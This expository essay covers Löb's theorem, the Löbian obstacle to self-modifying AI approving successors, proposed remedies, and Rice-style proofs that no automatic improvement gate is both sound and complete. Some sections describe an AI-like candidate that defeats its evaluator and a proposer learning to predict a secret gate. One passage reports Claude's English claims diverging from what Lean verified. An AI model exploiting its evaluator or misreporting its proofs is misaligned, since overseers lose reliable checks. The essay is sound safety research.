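The symbol ⊥ stands for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ means "T does not prove ⊥", or "T is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove this sentence if T is consistent and a program can list its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that the theorem concerns only proofs inside T. Mathematicians can often show by other means that T is consistent.

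### Löb's theorem and its proof

The soundness schema for T consists of all statements of the form □A → A, meaning "if T proves A, then A". People who rely on PA believe every instance of the schema for PA. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability. Three years later, Löb answered with a more general result, that T proves □A → A only if T proves A.

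One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove the statement "If PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though proving the statement seems to require no knowledge of primes.

The proof uses three facts about □, which logicians call the Löb conditions:

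1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. T proves □A → □□A.

The first condition holds because T can check the proof of A. The second holds because adding one line to a proof of A → B and a proof of A gives a proof of B. The third is the first condition proved within T.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel showed how to construct one for any formula, by a method similar to the one that lets a program print its own source code. Here we choose B so that T proves

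```
B  ↔  (□B → A)
```

In words, B is "if this sentence is provable, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of these lines:

```
 1.  B → (□B → A)         by the choice of B
 2.  □(B → (□B → A))      from 1, condition 1
 3.  □B → □(□B → A)       from 2, condition 2
 4.  □B → (□□B → □A)      from 3, condition 2
 5.  □B → □□B             condition 3
 6.  □B → □A              from 4 and 5
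 7.  □A → A               the assumption
 8.  □B → A               from 6 and 7
 9.  B                    from 8, by the choice of B
10.  □B                   from 9, condition 1
11.  A                    from 8 and 10
```

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any A, true or false, and show that a proof of B would give a proof of A. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to get from "A is provable" to "A". Line 8 is the sentence that B is equivalent to, so T proves B, and A follows.

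Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥. A theory that proves the whole soundness schema for itself proves every statement.

The eleven-line proof uses nothing about arithmetic except the three conditions and the sentence B, so a designer cannot avoid Löb's theorem by replacing "proves" with "knows" or "believes". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like B. The logics of knowledge assume "if the agent knows A, then A" for every A, so by Löb's argument they prove every A. The logics of belief assume only that the agent does not believe a contradiction, which is the same assumption for belief with ⊥ as A, so by Löb's argument they prove ⊥.

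### The missing step between parent and child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve the construction of agents like itself. In a simplified version of their argument, a parent and its child have the same goal G and theory T. Each performs an action b only if it has a proof in T of b → G (if b happens, then G holds). In the contract example, b is signing a contract and G is the condition that total spending stays within 100.

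Building the child is also an action, so the parent needs a proof in T that it leads to G. By reading the child's code, the parent can prove the first of these two statements, but it needs the second:

```
for every b:   if the child does b, then □(b → G)
for every b:   if the child does b, then b → G
```

Getting from the first to the second requires □(b → G) → (b → G), an instance of the soundness schema. The Löbian obstacle is that T proves this instance only for actions b for which it already proves b → G, and the parent could have approved those actions without the child.

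The parent might instead try to work out every action the child will take and prove each one safe. However, the Alignment Forum post *a simple model of the loebstacle* points out that this can rule out bad decisions only if the child is in some sense less intelligent than the parent. But the child is worth building because it will find proofs that the parent has not.

A parent that follows its rule strictly therefore never builds the child, even if an onlooker who trusts T can see that building it would be safe. If both agents instead used the stronger theory formed by adding the soundness schema for T to T's axioms, the parent would need the schema for that stronger theory. A theory that contained the schema for itself would prove that every action leads to G, so the rule would no longer exclude anything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on this obstacle as a study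 of how an agent can reason about its successors without falling into "inconsistency or conservatism".

Restricting the agents to safety properties reduces what the parent must prove but does not remove the obstacle. If T proved a false statement of the form "this never happens", there would be a counterexample that T could verify by calculation, so T would also prove a contradiction. For goals like the spending cap, the parent therefore needs to prove only that T is consistent, not the whole soundness schema. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency either.

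### Three generations of weakening theories

A parent can trust a child whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T₀ be the original theory, T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and T₂ be T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁. Each schema includes statements that cover all numbers at once, such as "for every n, if T₀ proves A(n), then A(n)" in the schema for T₀. Löb's theorem does not interfere, because none of these theories contains the schema for itself.

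Suppose the first agent acts on proofs in T₂ and considers building a second agent that acts on proofs in T₁. The first agent can prove that whenever the second takes an action b, T₁ proves b → G. An axiom of T₂ then lets it infer b → G, so it builds the second agent. It does not have to examine a third agent separately, because building one is among the actions b that the second might take.

The second agent can build a third that acts on proofs in T₀, because the axioms of T₁ include the soundness schema for T₀. The third agent cannot build a copy of itself in the same way, because T₀ does not prove that schema. Any fourth agent would have to use a theory weaker than T₀.

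Starting with T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand such steps before the lineage reaches T₀. An agent could instead use a single stronger theory that combines all the Tₙ, but it would have to choose a particular Tₙ for its child, whose lineage could then take only n more steps before reaching T₀.

Each step down also makes the agents less capable. Goodstein sequences show this when T₀ is PA. Such a sequence starts at some number and follows a fixed rule that usually makes it grow enormously before it falls to zero. T₁ can prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, whereas PA can prove this only for each starting number separately. If a patch's safety depends on the general statement, the second agent could approve it but the third would have to reject it.

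In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard describes the obstacle as a sequence of agents in which each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if the successor's theorems are a proper subset of its own. This holds for the tower of Tₙ but not in general. Let F be T₀ plus the false axiom "T₀ is inconsistent". Since T₀ cannot prove its own consistency, adding this axiom creates no contradiction, and T₁ can prove that F is consistent. But F proves that T₀ is inconsistent and T₁ does not, so F's theorems are not a subset of T₁'s.

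F also shows why a liveness goal requires more trust than a safety goal. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in T₀ and answers a user's request once it finds one. F proves that the user will eventually get an answer, which is false. A child that acted on proofs in F could therefore wait forever, even though its parent had correctly proved F consistent.

Two agents cannot avoid the loss of strength by having each agent's theory prove the other's consistent. Suppose that theory X proves Y consistent and Y proves X consistent. The following argument can then be carried out in X. If X were inconsistent, Y would prove this, because it can be verified by calculation. But Y also proves that X is consistent, so Y would be inconsistent, which contradicts what X has proved about Y. X therefore proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do. *Descending sequences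 in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives the general result that consistent theories of this kind cannot form a circle of any length in which each proves the next consistent.

Łełyk and Walsh describe an endless computable sequence of theories, whose theorems are all true, in which each theory proves the next one consistent. But for any such sequence, PA cannot prove the single general statement that every theory in it does this. There are similar sequences in which each theory proves that statements such as "every request gets a reply" are true if the next theory proves them.

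Such sequences do not exist for slightly more complicated statements, of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, ...", where a calculation can check the rest. An example is "after every fault there is a moment from which the system works properly for good". Logicians call a theory 2-consistent if all its theorems of this form are true. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved earlier that there is no computable endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. If the theories may prove some falsehoods, as F does, the sequence can be endless, with each theory proving the whole soundness schema for the next.

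### Changing what counts as permission to act

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, asks how much of this difficulty comes from the rule that tells an agent when it may act. He imagines a machine M that reasons in a theory, here T, and may perform a certain action once it has proved a certain sentence. In four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, M cannot act although it seems that it should. The obvious change is to let a proof of □A permit whatever a proof of A permits:

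| Weaver's name | What M has proved | What M needs | Does accepting □A help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | □A, from an assistant's report | A | yes |
| Reflective trust | □A, by its own reasoning | A | yes |
| Reflectively coherent trust | for every n, □A(n) | for every n, A(n) | no |
| Disjunctive trust | A or □A | A | no |

In the case of naturalistic trust, M has built an assistant that searches for proofs in T, and the assistant reports that it has found a proof of A. M can prove that the assistant makes no mistakes, but from this it can conclude only □A, that A is provable in T. Under the original rule, M must fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

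In the case of reflective trust, M has a short argument that a proof of A exists, and even a method for writing it out, but the proof might be astronomically long. Neither case is a problem if M's designers let it act on □A. This is safe if T is sound, which the designers can believe without M having to prove it. Milawa's higher levels similarly accept a conclusion once a longer proof of it is known to exist.

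Reflectively coherent trust concerns a condition on all numbers. Goodstein sequences are an example when the theory is PA, because PA proves that it can prove each case but does not prove the general statement. Accepting "it is provable that, for every n, A(n) holds" does not help, because M has only "for every n, it is provable that A(n) holds".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some better theory could always go from proving "for every g, □A(g)" to proving "for every g, A(g)", and Weaver proves that no consistent theory can. Let A(g) be "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation confirms this, so T proves A(g). If g is the code of such a proof, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "for every g, □A(g)". If T could always take the step, it would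 also prove "for every g, A(g)". That sentence means that T is consistent, so a consistent T cannot prove it.

For an example of disjunctive trust, let A now be the same sentence, "T is consistent". T proves "A or □A", because either T is consistent or it proves everything, including its own consistency. Either half would permit the action, but M cannot prove either if T is sound. Also accepting □□A, □□□A and so on does not help, because M cannot prove those either.

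Weaver shows that M cannot safely ignore the word "provable" and let any sentence permit whatever it would permit with every □ removed. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1", which is a form of Gödel's second theorem. Removing both mentions of proof leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. Weaver's solution replaces provability with a weaker notion he calls assertibility.

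### Finished proofs and future proofs

Delegating decisions requires more than accepting a report. When M's assistant reports a proof of A, M can follow a changed rule and act on the particular sentence □A. But a parent that builds an independent child has to affirm in advance every judgement the child might make. Weaver notes that the parent could avoid this by forbidding the child to act, so that it only proves theorems for the parent. For a self-modifying machine, he suggests, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

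The spending agent's update rule U avoids the obstacle because each patch comes with a finished proof about that patch. U only checks the proof's steps, which requires no theorem about the soundness of T. Only the owners' induction over versions, made outside the system, assumes that T is sound. The obstacle would return if the owners changed U to require a proof that the patched version and every later version will obey the cap. The patch writer could prove that U will install a later version x only if □(x obeys the cap), but the new proof would also have to show that x obeys the cap.

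The obstacle can also arise within a single patch. If a version buys an item only when `p ≤ left`, T can prove that it obeys the cap however many purchases it makes, because the proof does not involve provability. But whether the version that signs contracts obeys the cap depends on whether its future proofs are right. If those proofs are in T, U could not accept that version based on its method alone. The proofs would have to be in a weaker theory that T can prove sound.

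The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents only a certificate that depends on the soundness of the successor's future proofs in a theory at least as strong as the certifier's own. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in concluding that it forbids "full certification of a structural successor". Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does seem to face this obstacle, because the value of a rewrite can depend on which further rewrites the new proof searcher will accept.

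Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, has built a system that lets a program modify the interpreter that runs it only if the Lean kernel accepts a finished proof that the change adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. For example, this gate allows a change that makes `(2 3 4)` mean 2 × 3 × 4, since `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3, but refuses one that would double every numerical result. A program can also change the gate's policy, but only through another gate one level up. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

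## Ways round the Löbian obstacle

Amin's gate avoids the obstacle because the programs behind it never have to prove that the gate is sound. Other remedies let a system approve successors that will act on their own proofs, but each remedy adds an axiom, restricts goals, relies on a notion weaker than truth, or gives up certainty.

### A gate that the system never has to justify

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student with experience of AI and program verification, defended the fixed gate in an online debate with Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher. Steinhardt imagined a program that picks its actions with a function `chooseAction`, which it may replace. Comparing two arbitrary functions is very hard, but the system writes the new function itself and can write one that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide all states of the world into finitely many regions and draw an arrow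 between two regions whenever some state in the first can lead to some state in the second. The resulting map includes every route the program can take, and perhaps some it never takes. A computer can check the whole map, and if no route leads to overspending, the program cannot overspend. Where the map is too crude, each change could come with a safety proof. Steinhardt accepted that the system would reject changes that are safe but not provably safe.

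Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work starts from exactly this proposal. Steinhardt trusted the gate because he took it for granted that a change with a safety proof is safe, which is the soundness schema. Let T be the theory that the spending agent's update rule U uses, and let T⁺ be T plus the soundness schema for T. Then:

```
T proves:    for every w, if U installs w, then □(w obeys the cap)
T⁺ proves:   for every w, if U installs w, then w obeys the cap
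```

The owners can prove the second line once in T⁺ and then switch the agent on. The agent works in T, where it can prove the first line and can also prove "w obeys the cap" for any single patch that has a finished proof.

This is enough as long as the agent only submits patches. Another participant in the debate described a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box, next to a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The robot may rewrite any of its code, including the module, but only if the module approves the change. If the robot proposes replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one, the module has to establish that both routines give the same output, without having to establish anything about its own soundness.

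The fixed gate is not enough when the agent has to decide whether to trust another gate. Suppose the spending agent wants to rent a second computer and run an independent buyer there, with its own budget and its own copy of U. The agent can prove that the copy will install only patches with valid proofs, but it cannot conclude that those patches will respect the budget. The owners could solve this by permitting the agent to start any machine that runs an exact copy of U and whose first version has a finished proof. This permission is not an axiom, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it, and the owners can justify it in T⁺. But it covers only exact copies of U. If the agent invents a better gate that uses a stronger logic, it has to wait for somebody outside to judge that gate.

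### A parameter that counts down

Fallenstein's own remedy, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent approve successors that use the same theory as itself. It adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and one axiom for every formula φ:

```
(κ > 0 and □φ(κ))  →  φ(κ − 1)
```

Here □ means "provable in the extended theory Tκ". If Tκ proves a statement about κ, the axiom gives the same statement about κ − 1, provided κ is not zero.

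At step t, an agent does b only if it has a proof in Tκ that doing b keeps spending within the cap for the κ steps from t onwards. Suppose a parent considers building a child at step t that will follow the same rule from step t + 1. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the child will have a proof in Tκ that its action keeps spending within the cap for κ steps from t + 1. By the new axiom, spending stays within the cap for κ − 1 steps from t + 1. Building the child costs nothing at step t, so spending stays within the cap for κ steps from t, as the parent's rule requires. The parent can therefore build the child, and the child can build a grandchild in the same way.

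Adding these axioms does not create a contradiction if the axioms of T are true. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially, so every theorem of Tκ is true for κ = 0. If κ is 1, the new axioms require only that theorems be true for κ = 0, which we have just shown. The same argument covers κ = 2, 3 and so on. Every theorem of Tκ is therefore true for every value of κ, and an outside observer can conclude that the lineage never breaks the cap.

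The agent itself cannot reach this conclusion. All theorems of Tκ are true for κ = 0, so Tκ cannot prove even that κ is at least 1. As far as the agent can prove, its guarantee might cover no steps. It accepts this because its goal only concerns the next κ steps. A spending cap is easy to state in that form, but the form causes problems for an agent that weighs costs against benefits. Suppose it must choose between 5 units now and 50 units that a successor would earn in twenty steps. If only the next κ steps count, it cannot prove that the second option is worth anything.

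One variant removes the link between κ and time to allow any goal, but it is vulnerable to what MIRI researchers call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button eventually. Each agent proves that an identical successor will ensure this, then builds the successor without pressing the button, so nobody ever presses it. In response, the variant was restricted to safety properties, which are goals whose failure would show within a finite time.

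Other versions replace the whole number with an ordinal. The ordinals continue the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1 and so on. Any countdown through them ends after finitely many steps. But the first step down from ω can lead to any whole number, so the length of the countdown isn't set until that step. Fallenstein worked on an ordinal version for goals such as "do this eventually, but choose the deadline later".

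A more ambitious attempt was meant to let agents prove that their lineage never has to end. It listed the ordinals below some fixed ordinal as α₀, α₁ and so on, and allowed an agent to do b if, for some n,

```
Tκ proves:   αₙ < α_κ  →  (b → G)
```

Its author later found an error. The argument required a step from α_κ to its immediate predecessor, but some ordinals, such as ω, have none.

### Reflection with a large cardinal

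In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL4, the prover in which Davis and Myreen had verified Milawa. The principle lets a user infer φ from "HOL proves φ". HOL cannot prove such a principle for itself, so the user has to assume that a large cardinal exists. A large cardinal is an infinite size so great that HOL, if consistent, cannot prove that any set has it. With this assumption, one can construct a model of HOL inside HOL, which is a collection of sets in which HOL's axioms, and therefore everything HOL proves, are true.

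But φ in the model is a statement about the model's sets, and the user wants to know whether φ itself is true. Fallenstein and Kumar's program therefore produces, for each φ, a HOL proof that the two statements are equivalent. They extended the method to systems that replace themselves and called the extension model polymorphism. It assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, and a parameter like κ counts how many of them an agent relies on, so that each successor can rely on one fewer.

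Set theorists routinely work with much stronger assumptions, and few of them doubt this one. It still enlarges the trusted base, because no checker can confirm it. Each level can justify only the levels below it, as in the tower of theories T₀, T₁ and T₂. The advance is a working prover that carries out this reasoning, with a machine-checked proof for each use.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver keeps the usual notion of provability and adds a second notion beside it. Write W(A) for "A is assertible", meaning that A has a perfect rational justification, or warrant. The axioms are:

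```
W(A or B)             ↔   W(A) or W(B)
W(A and B)            ↔   W(A) and W(B)
W(for all n, A(n))    ↔   for all n, W(A(n))
for some n, W(A(n))   →   W(for some n, A(n))
W(A → B)              →   (W(A) → W(B))
A                     →   W(A)
```

One further axiom states that all the other axioms of the system are assertible. The system can then prove that everything it proves is assertible, by going through any proof line by line. The axioms are assertible, and when a line follows from two earlier assertible lines, the fifth axiom above makes it assertible too. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

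The list deliberately omits W(A) → A because it would make the system inconsistent. The problem comes from a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, the last axiom in the list would make it assertible, which contradicts L, so the system proves that L is false. If W(L) → L were also an axiom, the falsity of L would imply that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so the system would prove both L and its negation. The logic must also omit the rule that every sentence containing W is either true or false, because with that rule the system would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

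Weaver then lets a proof of W(A) permit any action that a proof of A permits. This handles the two situations that accepting □A could not. From "for every n, □A(n)", the machine can derive "for every n, W(A(n))" and then W("for every n, A(n)"). From "A or □A", it can derive W(A) in either case.

The safety of acting on W(A) has to be established from outside the system, because the axioms would remain consistent even if every sentence counted as assertible. Weaver proves that if the base theory's axioms are true, the system never proves W(A) for a false statement A of arithmetic, nor W(W(A)), and so on. Consistency of the base theory is not enough. If the base theory is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", the system proves W(0 = 1). W(A) then follows for every A, so the machine is permitted to do anything.

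For successors that act independently, Weaver uses a series of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each one more than the next. Agent 1 may act on a proof that its action makes G assertible, with W applied κ₁ times in a row. Agent 2 needs only κ₂ applications. Agent 1 can prove that agent 2's conclusions are assertible. This adds one W to agent 2's κ₂, giving the κ₁ that agent 1 needs. All the agents therefore use the same theory.

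No ordinary whole numbers can serve as values for all of these κs, because whole numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent if the base theory is, because a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite selection. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem can be solved without some such oddity. He assumes but does not prove that his safety result carries over to this larger system.

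Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, also changes what an agent has to prove. He suggests that basic tiling works if an agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of trying to prove safety directly. He notes that the idea is at least a decade old. Here too, an onlooker has to trust the logic to get from "a safety proof will exist" to "the result is safe".

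### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

Löb's proof uses three conditions, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes dropping the third. For beliefs, this condition means that an agent who believes A also believes that it believes A. The proposed logic requires only that an agent who believes A considers it possible that it knows A. It keeps the assumptions that knowledge is true and beliefs are consistent.

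This does not remove the contradiction for knowledge. Let M be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, then M would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know M, which means that M is true. This proves M, and the logic has a rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows M, which is a contradiction. The argument, which goes back to work Richard Montague published in 1963, does not use the third condition. According to the paper, realistic agents can consider self-referential sentences, so its logic of knowledge needs a further restriction.

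The argument does not apply to belief, since beliefs need not be true. But the third condition cannot be dropped for a gate that relies on formal proofs, because a theory with enough arithmetic can describe how its own proofs work. The proposal might suit an agent with incomplete knowledge of its own beliefs, though the paper has no theorem about building successors.

Some researchers use Löb's theorem instead of avoiding it. Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length and used it to design programs that read each other's source code and cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

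### From proof to probability

An agent that never demands certainty may avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would tile. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport set out to show this in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

They recommend starting from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. One can think of each statement as a share that pays 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, with the probability as its price. The prices change as a theorem prover produces more results. Fully consistent prices would leave no opportunity for a guaranteed profit, but computing them is impossible in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require only that no trader with a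 reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later judgement. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its present probability for a statement is at least about p, given that its later probability for that statement will be above p. This is a probabilistic counterpart of "if I will prove it, then it is true", and it leads to no contradiction. But the result describes the long run and does not establish how soon the trust becomes reliable. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

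In Demski and colleagues' definition, one agent trusts another, relative to a set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property tiles if earlier stages of an agent trust later ones in this sense. The definition also applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to an AI system that could interfere with people's decisions.

Many standard ways of making decisions do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks an agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse. Before the toss, such an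 agent would want to turn itself into one that pays.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Under UDT, an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent using a version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. The proof is short because every policy with self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. The researchers find this result unsatisfying, since nobody can build a powerful agent that settles all its future decisions in one calculation.

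In the other version, the agent settles each decision when it arises. Their main theorem concerns this version, and its proof amounts to a chain of comparisons:

```
value of modifying myself so that my later action is a
   =  value of not modifying, if my later action is a anyway
   ≤  value of not modifying, if my later action is the best one
   ≤  value of not modifying, if my usual method picks my later action
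```

The agent needs to know only that it will use its usual method later, not what it will do. A parent agent needs the same kind of trust in a more capable child agent.

The assumptions are strong. A self-modification can change only one later response, and the agent's separate decisions must be coordinated, which can fail. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 90% likely to be red, its expected payoff is $4.50 for red and only $1 for green. It may therefore choose red both times, and would do better to change how it decides.

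The last step of the chain also requires the agent either to know in advance how good its later choice will be or to overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their results mathematical sketches.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken that last assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is too low by at most ε, a self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving things alone. The paper argues that, under further conditions, a learning agent's average error tends to zero. Even if this is right, large errors can keep occurring, ever more rarely, while the average tends to zero, for example at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. One such error could lead the agent to make a self-modification that nobody can undo. Demski and colleagues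 had warned that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will not see all the consequences in finite time.

Demski's more recent work is closer to the situation in AI companies. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile for applicants to a research training programme, he now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and instead models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.

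*What comes with cheap math?* describes a 2026 project on this question, which the essay's author carried out with Anson Berns, largely using the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. The project takes results from epistemology about when to defer to an expert and translates them into the setting of logical induction. Claude wrote proofs in Lean, but the author had not yet read them or even the formal statements of the theorems. Big gaps turned up several times between what Claude had claimed in English and what Lean had verified. The project's mathematical model also ignores self-fulfilling predictions, among other things, so it is too early to rely on any of the results.

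### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Steinhardt doubted that the Löbian obstacle deserved so much attention, since people predict themselves and each other fairly reliably without running into it. Everything he had seen of AI, verification and program analysis supported his doubt, and he wanted concrete examples. Fallenstein could offer toy models but no example of a real-world general AI system that meets the obstacle, because nobody could write down such a system.

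Fallenstein thought that existing verification methods would not extend to self-improving systems. These methods follow a given program step by step, as in the proof that the division loop stops. Designers of a self-improving system cannot reason this way about its millionth successor, which a far more capable system will have designed. Instead, they have to argue that each version builds only safe successors. In Fallenstein's view, the first version needs the same argument, because it cannot understand the later designs either.

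Fallenstein also proposed a thought experiment in which a copy of Steinhardt's mind, running on a computer, tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. He expected the copy either to end up with different values or to give up most of the changes for lack of confidence. Formal proof was the only way he knew to reach the necessary confidence. Steinhardt replied that this example did not describe their disagreement well. He largely accepted Fallenstein's next guess about his view, that some more human-like form of reasoning is likely to be safe enough without being subject to Löb's theorem.

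Another participant argued that MIRI was probably mistaken, because experts in model checking and theorem proving had mostly ignored its claim or denied its importance. Their reaction is weak evidence, because few of them were working on programs that design their own successors.

Demski has since lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with solutions that look less suspicious, and he considers trying to prove a safety condition for every action the wrong aim. But he still regards trust in successors as a central problem. When somebody suggested keeping the learning algorithm fixed and letting the system improve only within it, he replied that nobody knows how to ensure such a system won't contain agents with their own views on self-improvement.

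Steinhardt seems to be right about the code changes that AI companies accept today, because each patch is finished before anyone decides whether to accept it. Fallenstein's argument applies once a system has to approve, without human help, a successor that will rely on proofs nobody has found yet.

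## What no automatic gate can decide

Steinhardt's fixed gate would reject some changes that are safe but not provably safe. A better gate might reject fewer of them, but no program can correctly sort every possible change into good and bad. This limit applies to any gate that runs as a program, even one that uses no proofs. It is separate from Löb's theorem, which concerns what a system can prove about its own logic.

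### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts on that input. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

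The proof shows that a program that could decide the property could also decide halting. One example is the property "obeys the cap", with purchases counted as output. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that runs M on w without buying anything and, if that run finishes, spends 150 units. The new program breaks the cap if M halts on w and obeys it if M runs forever. Deciding whether the new program obeys the cap would therefore decide whether M halts on w, which Turing proved no program can do for every M and w. The same construction works for any other property of this kind, with the overspending replaced by the behaviour of a program that has the property if a program with no output lacks it, and lacks the property otherwise.

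Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether the update-rule section of a patch consists of exactly the bytes U, which a simple comparison settles. It also does not rule out a proof that one particular program obeys the cap.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Brian Moser and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence apply this kind of argument to gates. Let p be the current version, q a candidate to replace it, and J a score for how good a program really is, even if nobody can calculate it. Then q is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate V takes p and q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

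```
V is sound:      for all p and q,  if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p)
V is complete:   for all p and q,  if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1
```

Their Theorem 1 is that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let J be 0 for every other program. Suppose that V were sound and complete, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Now write a candidate q that does this on input 0:

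```
run V(p, q)
if V accepts q, output 0
if V rejects q, output 1
```

To run V on itself, q needs its own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a fixed p the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by running a copy of it. They see this candidate as the formal counterpart of an AI system that exploits its evaluator instead of doing the task well. A Lean formalisation covers this theorem and the next two numbered theorems, which are about searching for improvements.

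### Searching, randomness and secrecy

An automated research system only needs to find one good change among the proposals it receives, not judge every possible candidate correctly. In Theorem 2, a searcher gets p and the source code of the program that generates the proposals. The searcher must always halt and return either one of the proposals or "none found". It is sound if every proposal it returns is an improvement, and weakly complete if it returns a proposal whenever the proposals include an improvement.

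No searcher can, for every generator, both avoid returning a program that is not an improvement and find an improvement whenever the generator proposes one. Consider a generator that proposes q first and then only copies of p. On input 0, q runs the searcher on this same generator, then outputs 0 if the searcher returned q and 1 if it did not. If the searcher returns q, then q is not an improvement. If it returns "none found", it has missed q, which is now an improvement. If it returns a copy of p, that is not an improvement either. Rice's theorem alone does not give this result, because it is about classifying programs, not finding one good example.

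Randomness doesn't help. Suppose that a gate flips coins, accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts any other candidate with a probability of at most 1/3. If the gate halts however the coins fall, it can use only finitely many sequences of flips on a given candidate. A deterministic program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out. This result only rules out gates that meet these bounds on every candidate, so a gate may still have a low error rate on the changes it usually receives.

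The candidate q, on which the gate fails, exists even if designers keep the gate's code secret. Secrecy is meant to stop anyone from constructing q on purpose, but a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. If the gate has a memory, such a candidate exists for each state of that memory. The theorems do not cover a gate that asks a person to decide, but this is no evidence that the person would decide correctly.

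### Time limits and the scores they miss

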